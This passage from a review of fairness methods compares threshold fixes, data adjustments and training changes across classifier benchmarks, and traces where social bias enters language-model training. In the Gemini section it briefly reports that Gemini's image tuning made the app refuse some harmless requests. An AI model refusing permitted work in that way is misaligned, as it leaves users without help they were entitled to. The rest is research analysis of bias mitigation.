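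However, a higher true-positive rate doesn't mean higher accuracy, and a study that measured accuracy found levelling down in tabular data too. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) applied equalised-odds thresholds to four prediction tasks using US census data. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Plain accuracy exaggerates the damage when one outcome is much more common than the other. On a measure that weights both outcomes equally, the population lost 5.7 points and the worst-served group lost 3.2. Thresholds that narrowed a gap by race or sex kept accuracy within one point of the ordinary model's only 1.7% of the time.

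Companies can also reduce differences between groups by offering fewer opportunities. Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* examined a platform that had to show important advertisements, such as those for jobs, equally often to different groups. When advertisers competed strongly for space, the platform could comply by showing fewer of these advertisements, which left some users worse off and none better off. Requiring it to keep the total number constant ensured that at least one group benefited. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found a similar problem in a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement did not prohibit reducing the total.

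### Eight evaluations of one fix

Most studies of thresholds use a few familiar datasets. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) reports eight evaluations of Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a free tool based on the method of Hardt and colleagues. Two of the evaluations used the same law-school records, so the table covers seven data sources. It gives the results for one type of model, gradient boosting. The gap is the largest difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points.

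| Prediction | Groups | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Race | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Income | Race | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| School mathematics results | Sex | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Use of health care | Race | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Default on consumer loans | Income | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Default on farm business loans | Type of business | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Narla tested two or three types of model in each evaluation, for a total of 21 combinations of model and evaluation. The thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where it began above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it began below 5.

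The failures at the high end seem to come from how Narla applied and measured the fix. Four of the five involved reoffending or income, where tiny groups determined the result. The reoffending test included only one Native American and seven Asian defendants. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap in predicted income fell from 30.2 points to 7.8, instead of rising to 37.3.

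The fifth failure involved a random forest, a type of model that nearly memorises its training records. Narla had chosen the thresholds using the same records, on which the model was almost always right, so the thresholds didn't suit new people. They raised the gap for the mathematics results from 23.5 points to 36.3, whereas thresholds chosen on separate records reduced it to 0.7.

The evidence that thresholds harm systems that are already fair is weaker. In the three cases that got worse, the gap grew by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and the two larger increases were both in the farm loans, where the groups were types of business, not people. Still, a fix can do little good when the gap is one point, and estimating thresholds from a sample introduces errors. Narla sensibly recommends measuring the gap before applying a fix, and again afterwards on groups large enough for a reliable result.

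The consumer loans show why a small gap between groups isn't enough. At first, the model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. With the thresholds, the two rates were almost equal, but only because the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group. The true figure was 20%. A lender that rejected everyone predicted to default would reject rich and poor at nearly the same rate, but it would turn away many borrowers who would have repaid.

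Enforcing fairness may not have caused all of that increase. The original models used a standard threshold, whereas the tool chose thresholds that gave defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight, which by itself leads to more predictions of default. The same problem affects Narla's figures for lost accuracy, which vary widely. In one of the law-school evaluations, three models reduced the gap by 96–97%, but one of them lost 15.9 points of accuracy and another lost 1.0.

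### When Gemini drew diverse Nazis

An image generator makes no yes-or-no decision, so it has no threshold to adjust. Developers can instead train it further, or add instructions to a user's request before it reaches the model, for example to show people of several ethnicities. These fixes can fail when the request calls for a specific group.

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini app that created images of people. When users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, Gemini produced a racially diverse group, and it added people who weren't white to pictures of the American Founding Fathers (MobileSyrup, 2024). About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

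Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had wanted requests for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to return a range of people. Its "tuning" did not account for requests for which a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning consisted of further training, added instructions or both.

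Google's aim was reasonable for the football players, whose ethnicity the user had left open. But Google wrongly applied the same correction to requests where ethnicity was a matter of historical fact. A simple rule such as "diversify unless the user names a race" would not have prevented this, because a request for German soldiers in 1943 names no race. The system has to work out from the context whether variety makes sense, and testers have to try requests where it doesn't. Google could at least withdraw the feature quickly. The case is weak evidence against downstream fixes in general, because it involved one badly tested correction.

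### Why use them?

Downstream fixes, especially thresholds, require few resources. A developer can set thresholds for a finished model much faster than they can train a new one, and the same software works with any model that produces scores. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that one popular method of training with fairness constraints took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

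The methods that require more computation didn't produce better results, either. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on tables of census and health data. Earlier comparisons had often given some methods better underlying models than others, or had required thresholds to make groups exactly equal while allowing other methods to leave a gap. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt chose the model with the most accurate scores, regardless of its fairness, and varied its group thresholds to produce gaps of different sizes. At every size of gap, the result matched or beat all the other methods they tested. They didn't test images or text, where scores may be further from the best possible.

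This is compatible with the large losses that Tomar found on similar census data, because thresholds can achieve equalised odds with a smaller loss than other methods even when that loss is large. A developer can reduce the loss by accepting a small gap between the groups' error rates. In one example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of up to five percentage points removed the need for random decisions.

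Downstream fixes are also the only option for many organisations. A hospital or bank that buys a model usually can't retrain it or see its training data, and Narla notes that some vendors supply only predictions through an online service. If the service returns scores, the buyer can immediately set its own thresholds for each group. To do this, it needs reliable outcome data for a sample of people from each group. It must also know the group of every new person it assesses, which many organisations don't record.

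Finally, thresholds make the fairness criterion explicit. A bank that requires equal true-positive rates has to write down the groups it compares, the rate it equalises and the cut-off for each group. Customers and regulators can then dispute those choices, whereas the effect of rebalancing a dataset is hard to see in the finished model. The written record is also a legal risk, because it shows that the bank treats people with the same score differently depending on their group.

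## Do data changes beat downstream fixes in classifiers?

In most papers that propose a way to reduce bias, the researchers test it on datasets they chose, against a baseline they tuned themselves. To find out whether data adjustments or downstream fixes work better, researchers have to run both on the same tasks with equal care. Tan and colleagues, of Ohio State University and the Stevens Institute of Technology, did this for images in the NH-Fair benchmark. Cruz and Hardt ran the largest comparison for tabular data.

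### Thirteen methods on seven image datasets

NH-Fair uses seven public datasets.

| Dataset | Pictures | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 200,000 | Wavy hair | Men and women |
| FairFace | 100,000 | Ethnicity | Men and women |
| Facet | 30,000 | Whether a face is visible | Men and women |
| UTKFace | 23,000 | Gender | White people and others |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 17,000 | Malignant skin conditions | Lighter and darker skin |
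| Waterbirds | 11,000 | Water bird or land bird | Water and land backgrounds |
| HAM10000 | 10,000 | Malignant skin lesions | Younger and older patients |

Tan and colleagues compared ordinary training with thirteen other methods. Five adjust the data, and the other eight change the training process or the model's outputs. For each method on each dataset, they tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings, then averaged five runs. The benchmark took more than 10,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

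They measured accuracy on most datasets and AUC on the two medical ones, where most cases are benign and a model could have high accuracy without detecting any cancers.

### Fairness without harm

The "NH" in NH-Fair stands for "no harm". A method meets the benchmark's rule if its error is no higher than that of ordinary training for any group:

error of the new model on group g ≤ error of the ordinary model on group g, for every g

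This rules out levelling down and transfers between groups. But it doesn't require the gap to shrink, so a method that helps both groups can pass even if it helps the better-served one more.

The rule requires a good ordinary model as a baseline. Tan and colleagues found the best accuracy that any ordinary model reached for each group, then chose the model whose accuracies were closest to those figures. For example, if the best figures are 90% for group A and 85% for group B, a model with 90% and 79% is 6 points away. A model with 88% and 83% is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points away, so it becomes the baseline.

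For each of the other methods, the researchers looked first for versions that harmed neither group and picked the one with the smallest gap. If there were none, they looked for versions that helped the worse-served group at the other's expense, and only then for versions that harmed both. They made these choices on one set of pictures and checked the results on another. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of the model on balanced data, met the rule on all seven datasets during selection but on only two in the final check.

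### The winner depends on the criterion

The table shows the number of datasets on which each of eight methods did better than ordinary training. The first results column gives the benchmark's own count for the no-harm rule, and the other columns come from comparing the benchmark's average scores.

| Method | What it does | Harmed neither group | Narrowed the gap | Raised overall performance | Improved equalised odds |
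|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Rotates, shifts and otherwise alters pictures at random | 7 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Resampling | Balances how often the model sees each group | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bias Mimicking | Samples pictures so that group and label are unrelated | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| FSCL | Trains the model to represent people with the same label alike, whatever their group | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GapReg | Penalises differences between groups | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
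| MCDP | Penalises the largest local difference between groups' scores | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the group with the highest error | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| OxonFair (six datasets) | Adjusts a finished model's outputs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

RandAugment, a data adjustment, does best by a wide margin on harm and overall performance. On FairFace, for example, it raised accuracy for the worse-served group from 66.3% to 67.7%. But the better-served group gained more, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. RandAugment narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of seven datasets, so Tan and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that augmentation "consistently delivers parity gains".

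Someone who cares most about narrowing the gap between groups would choose a downstream fix, but that can make the classifier worse for every group. GapReg narrowed the gap on five datasets but lowered overall performance on six, including all the datasets about people. On HAM10000, a cancer-detection dataset, it cut the gap from 4.1 points to 3.1, but AUC fell from 84.7 to 82.6 for the worse-served age group and fell even more for the other group.

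MCDP, another downstream fix, performed best on equalised odds. It improved this measure on every dataset, though accuracy on CelebA fell from 86.6% to 80.3%. Its score of 99.5 out of 100 on HAM10000 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that classified every lesion as benign would score 100.

FSCL offers the best compromise. It narrowed the gap and raised overall performance on the same five datasets by changing how the model learns rather than the data.

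Many of these differences could be due to chance. Both of RandAugment's reductions in the gap were smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and so were four of GapReg's five. The fifth was on Waterbirds, where the groups are image backgrounds. Tan and colleagues warn against relying on that dataset because many methods that succeed on it do little for groups of people. Their way of choosing models also favours some methods over others. They selected first for low harm and then for a small accuracy gap, so a method designed to equalise odds may have done better under a different rule.

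The RandAugment results only weakly support the idea that balanced data produces fair models, because RandAugment doesn't use group information or balance the data. It improves image recognition in general, and the ordinary training it was compared with in the benchmark used only mirror-image flips. Resampling is much closer to what people mean by balancing a dataset, and it narrowed the gap only on HAM10000.

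### Tuning can matter more than the method

Tan and colleagues found that most methods designed for fairness don't significantly outperform well-tuned ordinary training. One of the most important settings is the optimiser, the procedure for adjusting a model after each batch of examples. On CelebA, ordinary training left a gap of 6.8 points with the SGD optimiser and 7.9 with Adam, a difference larger than the reduction GapReg achieved.

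They compared the effects of the optimiser, batch size (how many pictures the model processes before each adjustment) and model size. Across seven datasets and five measures, the optimiser made the most difference in 23 of 35 cases. No optimiser was best everywhere. Starting with a model already trained on a large general collection of pictures usually raised performance, but neither that nor using a larger model reliably narrowed the gap.

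Even the benchmark's baseline could have been stronger. The main comparison allowed only the SGD and Adam optimizers, but a separate experiment included two others. The table shows the results on Fitzpatrick17k.

| Method | Overall AUC | AUC for the worse-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, as in the main comparison | 89.7 | 88.4 | 2.9 |
| RandAugment | 91.3 | 90.2 | 2.5 |
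| Ordinary training with the AdamW optimiser | 91.4 | 90.5 | 2.1 |

Changing the optimiser therefore helped at least as much as the best data adjustment in the benchmark. RandAugment might also have improved with AdamW, so this result doesn't show that it is useless. However, a small advantage over ordinary training is poor evidence for a method unless both were tried with the same optimisers. Earlier studies often used one optimiser for everything.

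Developers can also combine the two kinds of remedy. On UTKFace, adding RandAugment to GroupDRO cut the gap to 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 for ordinary training, and slightly raised accuracy for the worse-served group. On HAM10000, the same combination lowered overall AUC.

Finally, Tan and colleagues gave the same tasks to general models that handle both pictures and text, without training them further. These models were trained on far more varied data than the small classifiers, but they still had gaps. Llama 4 Scout's gap on CelebA was 7.6 points, slightly worse than the gap with ordinary training. The models date from 2025 or earlier and differ from the classifiers in much more than their data, so this is only weak evidence about what broader data can do.

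### The case for thresholds

Cruz and Hardt found that group thresholds matched or beat every other method on tabular data. This is the best evidence for downstream fixes, partly because the study's design gave the other methods ample opportunity to do better.

They used a survey of medical spending and five prediction tasks from the US census (income, commuting time, health insurance, moving house and employment), each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people. They combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods, which gave 20 combinations, including the four models on their own. They trained each combination with 50 settings, making 1,000 models per task. Variations such as comparing only Black and white people brought the total to 11 scenarios.

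They measured unfairness as r, the largest difference between any two groups in true-positive or false-positive rates. Equalised odds requires r to be zero.

A fairness method usually lowers both r and accuracy, which makes models hard to compare. Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate with r = 20 points, and a model trained with a fairness penalty is 77% accurate with r = 5. Neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt's solution, "unprocessing", gives the second model the group thresholds that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness. If its accuracy rises only to 79%, the ordinary model has the better underlying scores. Setting the ordinary model's thresholds so that r = 5 should then give an accuracy of at least 77%.

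In their experiments, this worked on every task, within the margin of error. That is expected in theory, because if a model's scores are close to the best possible, setting thresholds on them is close to the best way to achieve equalised odds.

OxonFair, which also adjusts outputs, did poorly in NH-Fair, perhaps partly because the scores of image classifiers may be further from the best possible. Another likely reason is a shortage of data. OxonFair sets its adjustments on a tenth of each dataset, which for HAM10000 is about 1,000 images, only about 140 of them showing malignant lesions. Cruz and Hardt had data on at least 100,000 people for the same purpose in each census task.

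Their result is also weaker evidence against data adjustment than it seems. They tested only two methods that adjust data, both of which transform the columns of a table to hide information about group membership. They didn't test reweighing or resampling on their own. On two of the five census tasks, the best results came from setting thresholds on the most accurate underlying model, which had been trained on data adjusted with one of these methods, the "correlation remover".

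*Where to Intervene?* (2026) supports the same ranking for models trained on synthetic tables made with differential privacy. At a given level of performance, fixing the outputs reduced bias more, and more reliably, than changing the data or the training. The most consistent fix was reject option classification, which changes decisions about people close to the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group. It usually reduced accuracy.

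### What thresholds require

The main objections to Cruz and Hardt concern whether people can use thresholds, not whether the experiments were sound. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) stress in *ABCFair* that using thresholds requires knowing the group of every person assessed.

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) describes a method that estimates group membership when nobody has recorded it, but in most of the paper's tests, knowing the actual group produced fairer results. The method's scores stay fair only at the acceptance rate they were designed for, so a university that admits more students next year has to redo the correction.

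Defrance and colleagues also distinguish between decisions and scores. Thresholds equalise yes-or-no decisions but don't change the scores, so they have no effect when a judge sees a defendant's risk score and then decides. This is a serious limitation because people tend to want a human to decide in the cases where unfairness does the most damage.

Data adjustment doesn't help the buyer of a finished model, but *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) argues that it suits organisations that publish data. A statistics agency can adjust a dataset once, and hundreds of developers can then use it without any expertise in fairness. The paper proposes its own data adjustment but concedes that methods which change training have a performance advantage, since they optimise accuracy and fairness together. Defrance and colleagues are more sceptical, because a publisher can't guarantee that other people's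 models will be fair. They're right about the guarantee, but adjusting the data may still do some good.

Both sides of this argument usually measure accuracy against labels that may be biased. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data seemed to produce equal treatment by the usual measures. When the researchers used data from an audit study instead, a difference of about 10% remained. Defrance and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using records of 856 school pupils. They trained models on people's guesses about how the pupils would do and tested them on how the pupils actually did. This is a better test of whether a method corrects prejudice, but datasets with both kinds of label are rare and small.

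### Medical images

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models to compare ordinary training with ten alternatives on ten collections of medical images, including X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin. One alternative was resampling, and most of the others changed how the model learned.

None of the methods was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, AUC for the worst-served group or the gap between groups. The same was true when the researchers tested the models on images from a different source, where some methods that had ranked above ordinary training ranked below it.

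A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. Some datasets were small, with as few as 110 brain scans, and the statistical test compared rankings, so it didn't measure the size of each improvement. SWAD, which averages many versions of a model saved during training, ranked first for both overall and worst-group AUC, but it sometimes widened the gap between groups because it helped the better-served group more.

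Zong and colleagues suggest that the methods fail because each addresses one cause of bias, while real datasets have several. Resampling can correct a shortage of older patients, for example, but not a higher rate of wrong diagnoses in their records.

Choosing differently among ordinary models did help. Developers train many versions and usually keep the one with the best overall performance. Zong and colleagues instead considered only versions that couldn't be improved for one group without harming another, and kept the one that was best for the worst-served group. Among three selection rules, theirs had an average rank of about 1.5 on worst-group AUC, compared with 2.5 for the usual rule, and its overall AUC was not significantly lower. Developers need to know which group each image in a test set belongs to, but they don't need new training data or a special algorithm.

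*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) directly compared a data adjustment, reweighted sampling, with a downstream fix aimed at equalised odds. It looked at models that turn raw scanner data into pictures, which other models then use for diagnosis. The downstream fix left slightly less bias for sex, age and race. However, its median improvement for sex was only 16.5%, and in one set of brain scans the effects on classification went in both directions.

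### New data at equal cost

All of these benchmarks compare ways of using a fixed dataset of pictures or records, and none tests the effect of collecting more data from the group a model serves badly. Developers therefore can't use the results to decide whether to spend money on new data or on a downstream fix. The experiments with book reviews showed that adding real examples can help a group a great deal when the model has seen too few from that group.

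A fair comparison would give two teams the same model and the same budget. One team would buy data, and the other would tune the model, try fairness methods and set thresholds. A third party would then measure both models' errors for each demographic group, using people neither team had seen. None of the benchmarks described here makes this comparison.

A rough calculation suggests the answer depends on the budget. NH-Fair used about 100 hours of computing for each method on each dataset. At $2 an hour, that is $200, enough for fewer than 20 pictures at the $10.75 each that Sony paid for FHIBE. With so little money, downstream fixes would almost certainly work better. With more money, a team working on downstream fixes would soon have nothing useful left to buy except engineers' time. A team collecting data could spend $100,000 on about 9,300 pictures, nearly as many as there are in HAM10000,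 although medical images with reliable diagnoses would cost more.

Researchers could run this experiment cheaply with existing data by withholding most of one group's pictures from a large collection such as CelebA, then letting one team "buy" them back at a set price. This would overstate the benefits of collection, because the withheld pictures come from the same source as the rest and buying them back involves none of the fraud, refusals and recruitment problems that Sony met. It would still give an estimate of what closing the gap costs with more data and with technical fixes.

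## When in training can a language model's bias be reduced?

The classifiers compared so far mostly learn one task from one dataset, whereas a large language model learns in stages, often run by different organisations. In pre-training, it learns to predict words in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, its developer turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. A company that adopts the model may then fine-tune it on its own examples, or just write a prompt describing the task. The data could be changed or the model corrected at any of these stages, but the organisation that notices a bias often controls only the last one.

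### The bias transfer hypothesis

If a bias from pre-training passes into everything people later build on a model, the original developer is in the best position to fix it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, that social biases a language model acquires in pre-training turn into harmful behaviour on particular tasks after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, for two tasks.

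One task was to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each of 28 occupations, the researchers calculated

bias after fine-tuning = true-positive rate for "she" biographies / true-positive rate for "he" biographies

To measure bias before fine-tuning, they compared the probabilities that RoBERTa gave to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon".

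The other task was to flag toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers measured bias after fine-tuning as the classifier's tendency to flag harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before fine-tuning, they had RoBERTa complete sentences about each group and measured how negative the completions were.

They then tried to reduce the bias before fine-tuning. In the biography task, they subtracted a gender component from the model's representations of words, much like the fix for word embeddings that Gonen and Goldberg criticised. This reduced the bias in the pronoun test, but the fine-tuned classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". They also fine-tuned a copy of RoBERTa with random weights and no pre-training. Its biases across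 the 28 occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary model.

The fine-tuning data explained more than the pre-trained model's bias did. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio above. Reducing the pre-trained model's bias by as much as the correction did for nurses was associated with a rise of only 0.5%. This counts against relying on an early correction to last and suggests that developers should look carefully at the data for their own task.

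The share of women in an occupation helps to predict the bias. But when Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers of "she" and "he" examples, the pattern of bias hardly changed. They point out that balancing leaves the text of each biography as it was, so any other differences between men's and women's biographies remain.

The toxicity task shows why changing one stage of training can achieve so little. The researchers removed every comment mentioning an identity term from the fine-tuning data for both the ordinary RoBERTa and the copy without pre-training. The table gives the correlation between each version's biases and those of the ordinary fine-tuned model.

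| | All comments kept | Comments with identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| With pre-training | 1 (the ordinary model) | 0.93 |
| Without pre-training | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Either source of text was enough to produce much of the pattern, which disappeared only when the model had neither. The pre-trained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because the word appeared as an insult in the web text it was trained on. Removing pre-training isn't a practical fix, however, because without it the model was only 67% accurate even with all the comments, compared with 94% for the ordinary model.

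### When only the prompt changes

Many organisations never fine-tune a model. They write instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, without changing its weights. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025), a study from Apple, found that the model's biases do carry over in this case.

Their main test used 3,160 sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The carpenter phoned the nurse before she left" (an invented example). The model has to choose which person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated

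selection bias = how often the model chooses it when the pronoun is "he" − how often it does when the pronoun is "she"

They first calculated this from the probabilities the model gave to each answer without a task prompt, then put the same sentences into multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models tested. Among other characteristics, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

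A high correlation means the same occupations lean the same way, but the bias can still shrink. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the selection bias fell from 22 percentage points to 10 when the researchers used a prompt. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, it fell from 28 points with no examples to 15 with 100 worked examples that contradicted stereotypes, mostly about the occupations with the worst bias. The correlation with the original biases stayed at 0.91.

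Prompts written to reduce bias had inconsistent effects. Asking Llama 3 8B to explain possible stereotypes before answering slightly increased its bias. A method that first replaces the terms in a sentence with neutral placeholders cut the model's bias to 6 points and weakened the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed at 0.88 or above in the other three models. Stating made-up counter-stereotypes, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, cut Llama 3 8B's bias to 9 points and partly reversed its direction. A company could find such a prompt useful but would have to test it on its own model and task.

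The results of the two studies are compatible. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them to fit a large new dataset that has biases of its own. The studies also measured different things. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same measure with and without a prompt, so the two tests were nearly the same and a strong correlation was likely. Steed and colleagues compared pronoun probabilities with classification errors, but still found correlations of 0.43 for the biographies and 0.59 for the comments before they changed anything. Their argument against bias transfer is based on what happened when they altered the pre-trained model. Sivakumar and colleagues didn't alter theirs, and they make no claim about cause.

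They conclude that building fairer pre-trained models is the most direct way to reduce bias under prompting. This is reasonable advice about where to look, but they didn't train a fairer model to test whether it would help.

### What the sentence tests measure

To track bias through training, researchers need a test that works even on a model that can't yet answer questions. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet work on such a model because they only require it to assign probabilities to sentences.

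CrowS-Pairs consists of sentence pairs, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50% is supposed to be neutral. The revised English version has 1,677 pairs covering characteristics such as race, gender, age and disability.

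StereoSet works the same way but adds a third, meaningless sentence to each item. One item consists of "The chess player was Asian", "The chess player was Hispanic" and "The chess player was fox". The third sentence checks whether the model understands the language well enough for its choice between the other two to be meaningful. Researchers usually use a part of StereoSet that has 2,106 items on race, profession, gender and religion.

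Both scores count a tiny difference in probability the same as a large one. They can also reflect things besides stereotypes. For example, a model may give a higher probability to the sentence about old people because it resembles the proverb about old dogs.

### Following bias through 780 checkpoints

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, a November study by Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models whose developers publish their checkpoints and training data. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

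Bias appeared very early in training. In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, bias scores rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pre-training. In a run with more frequent checkpoints, the model's CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 54% after 5,000 steps and 58% after 20,000, about 1% of pre-training. After the early rise, the overall scores changed little, even in post-training.

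The untrained model's results also show that 50% isn't a reliable neutral point. Its score for religion was 21%, although it had learned nothing about religion. By step 20,000 the score had risen to 41%. Someone who saw only the later score might conclude that the model was biased against religious stereotypes, even though it had become much more likely to prefer them. Changes in a score are therefore easier to interpret than its distance from 50%.

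Yahia and colleagues think models learn stereotypes as part of learning which words go together. One piece of evidence is that bias and language ability rose together over the 40 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, with a correlation of 0.90 on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. This is weak evidence, because any two measures that rise early and then level off will be correlated.

They have better evidence from counting words in the training text. For a pair of words u and v, they calculated

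PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

P(u, v) is the probability of finding the two words within 40 words of each other. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if they appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they do so twice as often. One test sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people, and its counterpart describes it as full of diligent people. If "Italy" appears near "lazy" four times as often as chance predicts and near "diligent" twice as often as chance predicts, the PMI values are 2 and 1, and the difference of 1 measures the text's bias towards the stereotype.

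Before training, this difference was unrelated to which sentence the model preferred. From step 2,000 onwards, the two were significantly and positively correlated on both benchmarks, in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, after adjusting for sentence length and word frequency. In OLMo 2 1B, the correlation remained through post-training. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar pattern for gender in CLIP, and both findings are limited because nobody retrained the model on changed text.

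### What post-training leaves in place

The score could stay the same even if post-training changed how the model produces its biases. To check, Yahia and colleagues used causal tracing to compare three small models before and after post-training.

They first measured how much more probable a model found stereotyped sentences than their counterparts. Then they added random noise to the model's representation of the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference. Finally, they restored the original values at one point inside the model and calculated

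share recovered = (preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (original preference − preference with noise)

If the preference was 0.10 originally, 0.02 with noise and 0.08 after restoring one layer, restoring that layer recovered 0.06 of the 0.08 that the noise had removed, or 75%.

The layers that mattered were much the same before and after post-training. The researchers could take values from the pre-trained version and insert them into the post-trained one, or the reverse, with nearly the same effect. This is good evidence that post-training left the underlying associations in place. The strength of the preference changed a little. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell slightly in all three models.

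Sivakumar and colleagues found a similar result with their pronoun test. Post-training lowered the average bias of Mistral 7B from 41 points to 34 and that of Falcon 40B from 31 to 29, but the pattern of bias across occupations stayed almost identical.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, rather than bias against social groups. The researchers looked for answers that a model gave repeatedly. They called such a preference deep if it persisted when they put the question in 30 everyday settings, and shallow if it didn't. In Olmo 3 7B, deep preferences affected 10% of the questions after pre-training and 13% at the end of post-training, while shallow ones rose from 8% to 39%. Post-training can therefore add new preferences without removing the old ones, and a test that uses only one wording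 can't distinguish deep preferences from shallow ones.

### Does debiasing have to happen in pre-training?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that "effective debiasing requires interventions during pre-training". Their results show where the biases came from and that ordinary post-training left them mostly unchanged. But the results don't show that changing pre-training would remove the biases, or that no later intervention could.

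The researchers compared 25 models, each with a billion parameters, that were trained in the same way on different pre-training datasets. Some datasets left out a source, such as Reddit. Some mixed two large collections, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline, in different proportions, and some kept only the documents that a classifier rated as high quality.

The models had similar biases whichever data recipe they were trained on. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but the race score rose on one and fell on the other. Changing the proportions of Dolma and DCLM-Baseline had no consistent effect either. The StereoSet score was 61.0% with Dolma alone, 61.9% with DCLM-Baseline alone, and 63.5% with a mixture that was three-quarters DCLM-Baseline.

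One quality filter, which kept the 10% of documents that the classifier ranked highest, even had opposite effects on CrowS-Pairs in two collections. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points.

| Collection filtered | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon and Common Crawl | +3.70 | +2.00 |
| DCLM-Baseline | −1.85 | +1.00 |

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its data. The standard deviation of the final scores was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. If the recipe models vary as much, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs (1.21 × √2). Chance could then easily produce the fall of 1.85 points. The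 rise of 3.70 is harder to attribute to chance, but among 25 recipes a few large differences are likely to occur by chance.

Results for single characteristics are even less reliable. Across the ten seeds, the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance varied by 19.4 points. That category has only 72 pairs, so the range amounts to a difference of 14 pairs. A developer who left out a data source and saw this score rise by five points would learn almost nothing about that source.

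The recipes in Yahia and colleagues' experiment weren't designed to reduce bias. Quality filters select well-written or informative text, which may contain as many stereotypes as other text. A recipe that deliberately balanced the contexts in which groups appear might do much better, as balancing did for the image models in *CLIP the Bias*. The experiment shows only that choosing among ordinary datasets isn't a dependable way to reduce bias.

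The claim that post-training can't reduce bias is also not fully supported, because Yahia and colleagues examined models that had been through general post-training and didn't test any post-training designed to remove stereotypes. In the Fraunhofer experiment, fine-tuning on cleaned text weakened some gender associations and strengthened others. Later training can therefore change what a model has learned, but anyone who tries it needs to check for side effects.

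### From sentence preferences to chatbots

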